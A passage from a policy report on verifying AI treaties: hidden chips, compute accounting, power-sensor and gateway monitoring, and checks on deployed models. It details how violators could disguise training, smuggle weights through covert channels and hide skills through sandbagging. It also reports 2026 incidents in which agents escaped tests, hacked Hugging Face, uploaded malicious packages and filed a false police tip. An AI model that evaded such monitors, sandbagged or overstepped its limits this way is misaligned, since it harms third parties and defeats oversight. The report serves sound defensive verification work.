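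### What an undetected site could train

If each H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that, as in the earlier calculations, 1,000 of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Ten times as many chips would perform ten times as many operations in that time. The table compares these clusters with the judgments of Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s | Approximate power | Total after 29 days | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides the site |
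|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10²⁴ FLOP | Hard to detect | Likely to escape notice |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10²⁵ FLOP | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 10²⁶ FLOP | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but cannot be ruled out |

The calculation is conservative because it uses the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast. If the run still achieved 40 percent of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, each cluster would need about 15 days.

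A violator willing to wait also needs fewer chips. A FLOP threshold limits a run's total computation, however long it takes, so the 1,000 H100s in the first row would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 290 days. A cluster too small for satellites to pick out could therefore break a limit that seems from the table to require a site ten times as large. A developer who waits that long may end up with an outdated model, but it may still be the best in the world if everyone else has agreed to stop.

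Searching for buildings can thus support a ban at around 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site of 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach that total, which gives whistleblowers and spies time to notice it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, searching cannot provide much assurance by itself. The verifier would have to know where nearly all the chips are, which depends on the registry and on the honesty of each state's first declaration. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centers would need checking too.

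### Thresholds that shrink

Suppose negotiators set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because they believe a dangerous ability requires a training run of that size. How long that threshold stays accurate depends on how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a widely used estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in pretraining halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices people pay to run open models and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, estimates a factor of about 3 a year.

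More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. Unlike the older figures, this one includes the training that follows pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly others could match an ability that already existed. It found a rate between 16× and 60× a year, depending on how the data are averaged, and the author expected about 20× for the following year. This "catch-up" rate is the relevant one for an agreement, since the worry is that a small hidden project will repeat what a giant one did earlier.

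The table below gives the time until an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today needs only 10²⁵, which 10,000 H100s can perform in a month.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months |

Better chips shorten these times further. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing power of the largest site doubles every seven months, while the record for electrical power doubles every ten. These trends imply that a megawatt supports about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. A site just too small for satellites to pick out would therefore become more capable every year without looking any different. Including this effect shortens the time in the first row of the table from 25 months to about 19.

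The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress may be too high. Ho calls the evidence shoddy because companies rarely publish how much compute they used and developers can tune models to the tests researchers use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest gains came from a few changes that help big training runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade. If the same pattern holds at larger sizes, small clusters will catch up more slowly than the averages suggest. Ho also thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, including text that stronger models wrote. A halt on large training runs would cut off the supply of stronger models, though developers could keep learning from existing ones.

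Even at 3-fold a year, one of the slower estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of more than 200 in five years, so a treaty that reviewed its compute threshold every five years would be badly out of date at its first review. Lowering the threshold more often would extend the treaty to older chips and eventually to consumer graphics cards. If the compute needed fell 10-fold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²³ in three years, which 100 H100s could supply in a month. Inspectors who relied on finding buildings would then have to find one that draws no more power than a supermarket.

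## What does checking a training run add?

Checking training runs lets the parties restrict particular runs instead of limiting chips. A chip registry cannot show whether a data center is training a permitted model or a forbidden one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that a useful training run and a dangerous one need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. If verifiers can only count chips, the parties have to limit the chips themselves, which would also stop a lot of harmless work.

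### Shavit's scheme

Several later proposals build on Shavit's. While a model trains, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory, and those weights depend on everything the developer has done in the run so far. A copy of them therefore identifies the run. The scheme has four steps:

1. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts work at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example. It copies the weights in memory to the developer's storage and records a hash of the copy, either on the chip or on a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand.
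2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run. This contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, which is enough because a large run uses so many that they will probably pick one. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer presents the transcript of the run that produced those weights, and the verifier reruns parts of it.

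To rerun a segment, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The segment passes if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε,

where W is the developer's checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result and ε is a small allowance. The verifier needs the allowance because hardware noise makes even two honest repetitions of a run drift apart. Short segments keep the drift small, and they cost far less than repeating the whole run. The reruns would take place in a cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier never sees the data or weights.

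If the transcript passes, the verifier can calculate how much compute the run used, search its data for prohibited material and test the finished model. The verifier can do these checks months after the run, so they suit a declaration rule better than a halt.

Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because weights copied before a run crosses the threshold don't show that the developer kept going. A verifier who wants to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has to design the inspections around a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴. A developer might also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known formula.

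Forged transcripts are the harder problem, because the developer knows the run's true history and may be willing to spend more on inventing a false one than the run cost. Researchers had already fooled early versions of the rerun test when Shavit wrote, and Shavit left finding a provably secure version as an open problem.

### What changed after 2023

No known test is sure to catch every forged transcript, but forging one now looks harder. Baker and colleagues collect further tests, many of them from 2023 work by Choi and others. One requires the developer to show that the training data was in random order, which defeats forgeries that need carefully arranged data. Another checks whether each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data, as real models tend to. Researchers have tried these tests in only a few experiments, and someone may still invent a forgery that passes all of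 them.

Baker and colleagues also limit the computing power available to a forger. Shavit had to allow for a developer who would use twice the resources to hide a run. But inventing a convincing transcript also takes chips, and if the verifier can account for nearly all the developer's computing, few chips are left for the forgery.

The other large change is in how far the verifier trusts the chips. Shavit's firmware would run on hardware that the inspected state owns and may have designed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features, including those for confidential computing. If a flaw were in the silicon, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore describe ways to verify work with separate devices that engineers could attach to chips already in use. Reruns would still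 show whether the declared runs took place, but without logs inside the chips, the verifier needs other evidence that there were no undeclared runs.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting provides this evidence with the same argument that supports a halt on training, which is that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Cloud companies already bill their customers by the chip-hour. For a declared training run,

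chip-hours explained = operations in the run ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that the chip achieves. The verifier gets the operations from the developer's transcript, after checking it with reruns. An electricity meter on each server can show how long the chips were active.

A cluster of 20,000 H100s supplies 14.4 million chip-hours over 30 days. Suppose its operator declares a training run of 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 3.9 million chip-hours of inference for customers, and the verifier has separately confirmed the inference. At 40 percent utilization, the training run would use 10 million chip-hours, leaving half a million unexplained. Those could supply about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is not a concern if the agreement's limit is 10²⁵ FLOP.

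But the verifier does not know that the utilization was 40 percent. If the developer's engineers achieved higher utilization, the declared run took fewer hours and left more for something else. The table assumes a hidden run would be equally efficient.

| Utilization | Hours the declared run needed | Hours unexplained | What those hours could compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 10 million | 0.5 million | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |
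| 45 percent | 8.9 million | 1.6 million | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50 percent | 8 million | 2.5 million | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A verifier who cannot tell 40 percent from 50 percent cannot rule out a hidden run of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, which would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in its third month. Always assuming 50 percent would not solve the problem, because an honest developer who achieved 40 percent would then have two million more hours that it could not explain, and inspectors would investigate it every month.

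The error grows with the cluster. The operator of one million H100s with the same mixture of work and the same uncertainty could hide 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. Accounting this accurate could support a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on such a fleet if inspectors explained the remainder every few months, but it could not support a limit of 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues similarly think that verification with external devices in general suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction.

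The verifier could reduce the error by studying what similar clusters have achieved, or by helping the developer's engineers reach the assumed efficiency. It could also estimate operations from electricity, by multiplying the energy a chip uses by the operations it performs per unit of energy. But operations per unit of energy vary with the precision of the arithmetic, how much data the chip moves, its clock speed and its temperature. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing could fit within a given record of power use. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), that limit becomes much tighter once the verifier can rerun the declared work. Reruns and accounting therefore support each other, because reruns establish how much computing the declared work required, and accounting limits how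 much the developer could have used to fake it.

A developer could still pad its declaration with computations that it never performed or that served no purpose, to account for hours it used for something else. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier check the code for unused operations and for work declared twice, but they expect unused operations to be hard to catch.

### Three places to measure

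A verifier can collect evidence inside the chip, on the cables that carry data, or on the cables that carry power.

| Method | What it observes | Can engineers add it to existing chips? | What is unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in chip features | Code, weights and data as the chip uses them | In part, through new firmware, but insecure chips may need replacing | Stopping a state from tampering with its own chips, and recognizing disguised weights |
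| Network taps | Data that servers, racks or chips exchange | Yes between servers, but links between chips would need redesign | Working out from the traffic which program ran |
| Power sensors | Electricity use over time | Yes, for example by clamping a probe to a cable | Converting power into operations, and detecting work disguised as something else |

Chip features would give the most precise evidence if the verifier could trust them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that nobody has a working prototype of a chip that securely counts its own operations for a regulator. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years to get enough of these chips into use. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers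 them the weakest option against a determined adversary. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid trusting the firmware by using timing and memory measurements to infer whether a chip is busy. These measurements give some indication of how hard the chip is working but little of what it is working on.

Network taps produce far more data than anyone can keep. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on a server's connections would see about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The tap would therefore have to record random samples or process the data immediately. The most informative traffic runs between the chips inside a server, but it is about ten times faster and uses proprietary links that an outsider cannot easily tap. The operator may also encrypt traffic, in which case the verifier's equipment needs access to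 the keys.

Power sensors reveal the least about the content of the work, but they are the simplest to install, and researchers tested them most in 2026.

### Tests of power sensors

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights.

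They then disguised the training in four ways. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time until they added a second test aimed at the weight updates. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) found a similar pattern using measurements that chips report about themselves. Across nine types of chip, its method identified training with about 98 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 43 percent against the most effective disguise.

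Both studies taught a program to recognize training, so a disguise the researchers did not think of could evade it. In Kimpson's November 2026 experiment, the verifier instead records the permitted work on the operator's own chip, then flags anything that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, under each of the five disguises tested. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

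These results are impressive for a clamp on a cable, but the experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It also left out the disguise that had worked best in the earlier studies. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for one chip, but 20,000 chips with the same rate would raise more than 2,000 alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips at once.

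The recording of permitted work is another weak point. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of the recording that set the alarm threshold. The method then missed every window of the best-hidden run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. The verifier would also have to repeat the recording, because when the method relied on a short recording from one day, it flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

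A power meter on a whole building would be much less intrusive than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for signs of training in a building's power use. In most large runs, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. The program can follow this rise and fall even when its timing drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations, using only two meter readings a second.

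They tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and the best one avoided detection in up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, though, the program caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small training experiments, the disguised run also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. A violator with a limited supply of hidden chips might be deterred more by the extra compute than by the risk of detection.

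All the power data in that study came from a mathematical model, because the researchers had no measurements from a real cluster. The program also detects a rhythm in power use, so it flags other work with a similar cycle, such as weather simulations. This matters less if the agreement requires operators to declare everything they run, since an undeclared weather simulation would then be a breach too.

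### Recording everything that leaves

The June 2026 paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the tap on the cables that connect the data center to the outside world, because a hidden training run is of little use if the finished model can't leave the building.

All traffic passes through a gateway, which removes places where an operator could hide a message. It overwrites free fields in each data packet's labels and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible. The gateway also hashes the contents for the verifier, who can later pick some of the hashes and have the operator repeat the matching work in a secure facility. If the operator can repeat the work reliably, the cluster had little time for anything else.

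Each side worries that the other has rigged the gateway. The paper proposes using passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, to give both sides a copy of what each component sends. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side then has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

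Nobody has built the device, so the results so far are calculations. For a cluster of 100,000 chips serving a language model, the verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator about 1,260 petabytes of records. The drives for those records would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. More efficient storage could cut the amount by several orders of magnitude.

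The hard part is keeping the outputs from leaking information. Repeating a model's work does not always give exactly the same text, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to carry a message. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full speed could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Developers can reduce the leak by making their software give identical results every time, which some already do.

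Even a perfect gateway would not prevent a hidden computation whose useful result is short, such as the answer to a research question, or limit what enters the building. It also depends on inspectors making sure that data cannot leave any other way, including by radio. Taps inside the cluster could cover some of these gaps, but they would expose more sensitive data.

Small trials of such equipment have begun. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of H200s. A startup called Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100s with verification equipment and is letting a government-funded team try to defeat it. Lucid's trial is the more useful one to follow because that team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Neither company's account includes detection rates yet.

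### Training spread over many sites

Most of these checks apply to one cluster at a time, but a developer may be able to train one model across several. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to do this, because a secret run in one giant data center would be too conspicuous.

By the arithmetic in the example above, a cluster with half a million unexplained chip-hours a month would need about 14 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourteen such clusters working together could reach it in one month, though each would look acceptable on its own. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across every site a state controls, including sites owned by companies that claim to be competitors. Shavit makes a similar point about inspections and would treat all the owners as one.

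Spreading a run across sites also creates evidence. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates for all the weights at every step, so the sites would send each other enormous amounts of data. A gateway that hashes outgoing traffic would make that hard to conceal. A single exchange of one terabyte through the 40-megabit leak would take more than two days, while a normal training step takes about a second.

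This difference makes it possible to hamper large training runs by keeping chips in small groups with slow outside connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips. The connections would be fast enough to carry text for customers but too slow for the updates from a large training run. However, researchers are developing training methods that exchange data less often. Each improvement would force inspectors to slow the connections further, and at some point customers would notice.

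### Telling the stages apart

The stages after pretraining now take a large share of the computing. They include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. A rule that covers only pretraining would miss much of what makes a recent model capable.

Power sensors are poor at telling these stages apart because pretraining and fine-tuning both update weights in a regular cycle. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second in pretraining and 0.3 to 0.7 times in fine-tuning, so a run at 0.6 could be either. They also found that the probe could not distinguish a run that kept its updates from one that discarded them all and so trained nothing. Baker and colleagues conclude that sorting work into broad types is too coarse to complete any of their four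 subgoals by itself.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to check, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, which is inference. An operator could do this part on chips that it reports as serving customers. The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose might not stop it, since the answers are mostly text and need little bandwidth. Reinforcement learning also makes compute accounting less exact. Memory limits a chip's speed when it generates text, so utilization may be low and depend heavily on the software. If a developer declares 10 percent utilization for generation when better software could reach 20, it could finish the declared work in half the declared hours and use the rest for something else. That error is far larger than the one in the example above.

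Reinforcement learning makes it harder to verify a training run by rerunning it. To prevent forgery, the verifier would like the developer to commit to the training data before the run, or to show that its order was random. The developer can do neither in reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data during training. Shavit saw no obvious way around this in 2023. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the program that generates the data, which is plausible but untested.

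Still, a transcript is the only evidence discussed here that could distinguish the stages reliably, because it contains the code and data. To use it for a compute threshold, the verifier should probably count all the training behind a model, from the first random weights through the latest fine-tuning. Shavit's requirement that each run start from random weights would not work for fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. The developer would have to show that each stage began with the exact weights that an earlier verified stage produced.

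That chain has to include small runs. Shavit explains that a verifier who finds a fragment of weights on a chip cannot tell whether it came from a large run or a small one until the developer produces the transcript. An agreement that restricts only the largest training runs may therefore still require developers to keep records of nearly all their runs.

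## When must models in use be checked?

Training records and chip accounting can show how a developer made a model, but the harm that governments fear comes from what the model can do and how people use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype could hack. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work for the test, according to Virtualization Review (2026). A version with normal refusals takes about as much compute to train, so an inspector who knew only the size of the training run could not have distinguished it from the version with reduced refusals.

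Checking models also avoids the need to keep lowering compute thresholds. If a better algorithm lets a developer get a dangerous ability from a tenth of the compute, a test for that ability still works, provided that someone submits the model for testing.

Still, Harack and colleagues think the deployment of models is harder to govern than their development. People use models in many places and for many purposes, and the details are often private or secret. A small amount of use could be enough to design a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier might have to examine a large share of all requests. When they wrote, most ways of confirming that a model had produced a given answer were also many times slower than producing the answer. Researchers have since made these methods faster, but have made much less progress on the other obstacles. Checking use makes sense despite these difficulties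 when someone could do the harm with an existing model, without another large training run.

### What a test can establish

A high score on a test proves that a model has an ability. A low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a model can score low for other reasons. The questions may be poor, or the model may perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluators may also have allowed the model less computing per question than its users will. Harack and colleagues suggest that developers could declare limits on computing per question in an "inference plan", which inspectors would compare with actual use.

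A developer could cause sandbagging deliberately by training the model to hide a skill unless the request contains a password. Evaluators can try to bring the skill back by fine-tuning the model and testing it again, but they need access to the weights to do this. Some researchers are trying to build models that are hard to fine-tune, so that users cannot remove the safeguards. However, such models would be hard for evaluators to fine-tune too.

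A model might also underperform without anyone intending it, for example if its training made it reluctant to do certain kinds of work. Evaluators could look for this by giving the model matched tasks under two descriptions, say as safety research and as ordinary engineering. A clearly lower score under one description would suggest that the model could do better. But this method would not detect a model that held back on every hacking test, however the evaluators worded it.

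An agreement could make sandbagging more common. If a high score brings restrictions, the developer and its government both have a reason to want a low one. A verifier should therefore treat a high score as proof of a problem, but a low score only as a reason to look further, for example by checking the training records for signs that the developer taught the model to hide something.

### Is the running model the tested one?

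A passed test also means little if the operator then runs a different model. A verifier could check for this in four steps:

1. The developer commits to the weights by giving the verifier a hash of them.
2. Evaluators test those weights in a facility that both sides trust.
3. While the model is in use, the operator records the requests and answers and commits to the records.
4. The verifier picks some records at random, and the trusted facility recomputes the answers with the tested weights.

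The operator commits before it learns which records the verifier will pick, so it has little opportunity to tidy up the suspicious ones.

The same hardware noise that complicates reruns of training also complicates checks on models in use. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order varies with the type of chip and how many requests it is handling at once. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same request through the same model 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely word, and got 80 different answers.

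Their own method tolerates small differences but not large ones. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The random numbers come from a seed. If the verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same numbers, and only rounding should separate its results from the operator's. For each token it calculates

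gap = z(verifier's token) − z(recorded token).

The gap is zero when the two tokens match, which happened more than 98 percent of the time in honest runs. It is small when rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and tends to be larger if the operator used a different model. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

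Checking an answer takes less computing than producing it, because the verifier can feed the whole recorded answer through the model at once instead of generating it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast. Rechecking 1 percent of all answers would then take about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the computing used to produce them all.

They tried the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In one test, the model's weights were compressed from 16 bits to 4, a common way to save money. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished it from the uncompressed version with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC measures how well a test tells two groups apart, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than guessing.) Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

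The method worked less well when the honest operators used different types of chip. For the largest of the three models, it could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that chose randomly between the two most likely tokens 1 percent of the time. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, the method detected both within a few thousand tokens. An agreement could therefore improve detection by requiring the trusted facility to stock every type of chip that operators use.

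Two alternatives don't need the shared seed, but a determined cheat could exploit a weakness in each. A verifier could measure how likely its copy of the model finds the recorded text, but this test did little better than chance once the researchers adjusted the altered model's temperature to evade it. Or the operator could record compressed samples of the model's internal state. With these, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version. But an operator could write any text it liked, run it through the correct model and record the internal state, so the samples show only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

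These experiments mostly concern ways a cloud company might cut costs. A treaty verifier would worry more about a model fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, and the main experiments did not include one. Such a model might answer nearly all ordinary requests exactly as the tested model does and differ only on dangerous ones, so a random sample of ordinary requests would reveal very little. Amodo is building the method into its pilot system, which would be a good place to test it on such a model.

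Tolerance for rounding also leaves room for the hidden messages that worried the designers of the data center gateway. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier may not need this tolerance. Its method predicts the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip without changes to the standard software. The verifier must know the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the operator divided the model among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only this number of requests changes much during operation, so the operator would have to log it.

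Cryptographic proofs would let the verifier check an answer without having the weights, but they are very slow to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a proof for one run of a model with 70 billion weights took about 13.9 hours to produce, after 5.4 hours of preparation. Checking it took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proofs this slow to produce might be acceptable for a handful of disputed answers, but not for routine use.

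How many answers the verifier has to check depends on the rule. Suppose an operator uses the wrong model for 1 percent of requests, and each check is reliable. Then 300 random checks find at least one false record with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

But if the rule forbids helping with weapons, and one request in a million is for such help, the verifier must check about three million requests for the same confidence. For rules about misuse, it would be more practical to require a filter that examines every request, and to have the verifier confirm that the filter was running. Harack and colleagues allow for automated tests of this kind in their inference plans.

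### Why the weights have to stay put

A verifier can recompute only the answers that an operator recorded. If someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere, the verifier has no records of that use to sample. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring a model's use requires the verifier to know about all of it. They find it promising to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center, and then to monitor that data center closely.

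Searching for hidden chips cannot replace checks on models in use, because running a model can take far fewer chips than training it. A forbidden training run may take thousands of chips, but a finished one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200s. If a state could probably hide a cluster of 1,000 H100s, it could certainly hide one server. A few servers could not serve a large population, but they could run a model that helps a small team plan a cyberattack. Fine-tuning also takes relatively little computing, so a hidden copy might soon behave quite differently from the model that evaluators tested.

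Harack and colleagues describe a second approach, in which monitored chips run only models with an approved fingerprint. This would keep a stolen or altered model off most of the world's large data centers, but would provide no evidence about chips outside the agreement. The two approaches work best together, since a thief would then need both the weights and unmonitored chips.

For the same reason, no agreement can monitor every use of a model whose weights are public. Governments would have to decide which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish and accept that people will run less capable models unobserved. They would also have to limit how many data centers hold a restricted model. Companies like to serve customers from many sites, for speed and backup, but each additional site gives thieves another set of employees and network connections to exploit.

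### Models that only their developers use

A check at release comes too late to prevent harm during development, and tests of a public product don't cover models a company keeps for itself. Developers now use such models heavily. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside the labs, and that information about specific risks and incidents is not enough. The company's chief scientist went further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

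The 3.1 figure is useful, but outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI decides what counts as an agent-workday, which is not necessarily equivalent to a day of a researcher's work. A verifier would want to compare the figure with OpenAI's inference records, whether or not the agreement restricted the research.

The incidents of 2026 give a better idea of what a verifier would face. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and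 ran it. Anthropic had reached two victims by the time of the report, and neither had noticed an attack.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. It dated from January, and the first search had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those without finding another incident as severe.

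Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

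Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe, which is the most worrying result for a verifier. One type of monitor that the company tried afterward would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior. An inspector who relied on a developer's monitors would miss whatever they miss, so it would be better for inspectors to search the transcripts with their own tools.

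The behavior was also difficult to reproduce in a test. In a simulated version of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent. But in a replica of the PyPI case, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do if they believed the targets were real.

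In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that used a security flaw to run commands on a university's server and submitted real government forms. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide on July 18, which Anthropic discovered 72 days later. Outside of tests, while working for a company researcher, Mythos 5 used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query data that the agency charges for. The Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

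Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing its own transcripts, so an agreement that covers internal use should require developers to keep complete transcripts and commit to them as they go. It could also require a live safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Inspectors could check that such a classifier is running and read its alerts, which would expose much less of the company's research than reading every transcript.

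### The research exemption in EU law

The risks a rule covers can depend on when it begins to apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, and some lawmakers and legal experts doubt that it covers the risks of models still in testing, according to MLex (2026).

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Its sources said the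 incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Under the official's reading, the Commission can punish an escape but cannot inspect the test environment beforehand. Until a model escapes, regulators depend on what companies choose to tell them. Both companies briefed the Commission before the summer's incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but a state trying to hide a violation would not do the same.

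An international agreement could avoid this gap if its duties began when anyone, including the developer, first used a model. Taken literally, that rule would cover thousands of experimental versions that run for an hour and are then discarded. A reasonable compromise would cover only versions above a certain size or ability, starting when they can act on other computer systems, because the 2026 incidents became possible at that point.

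### Weapons

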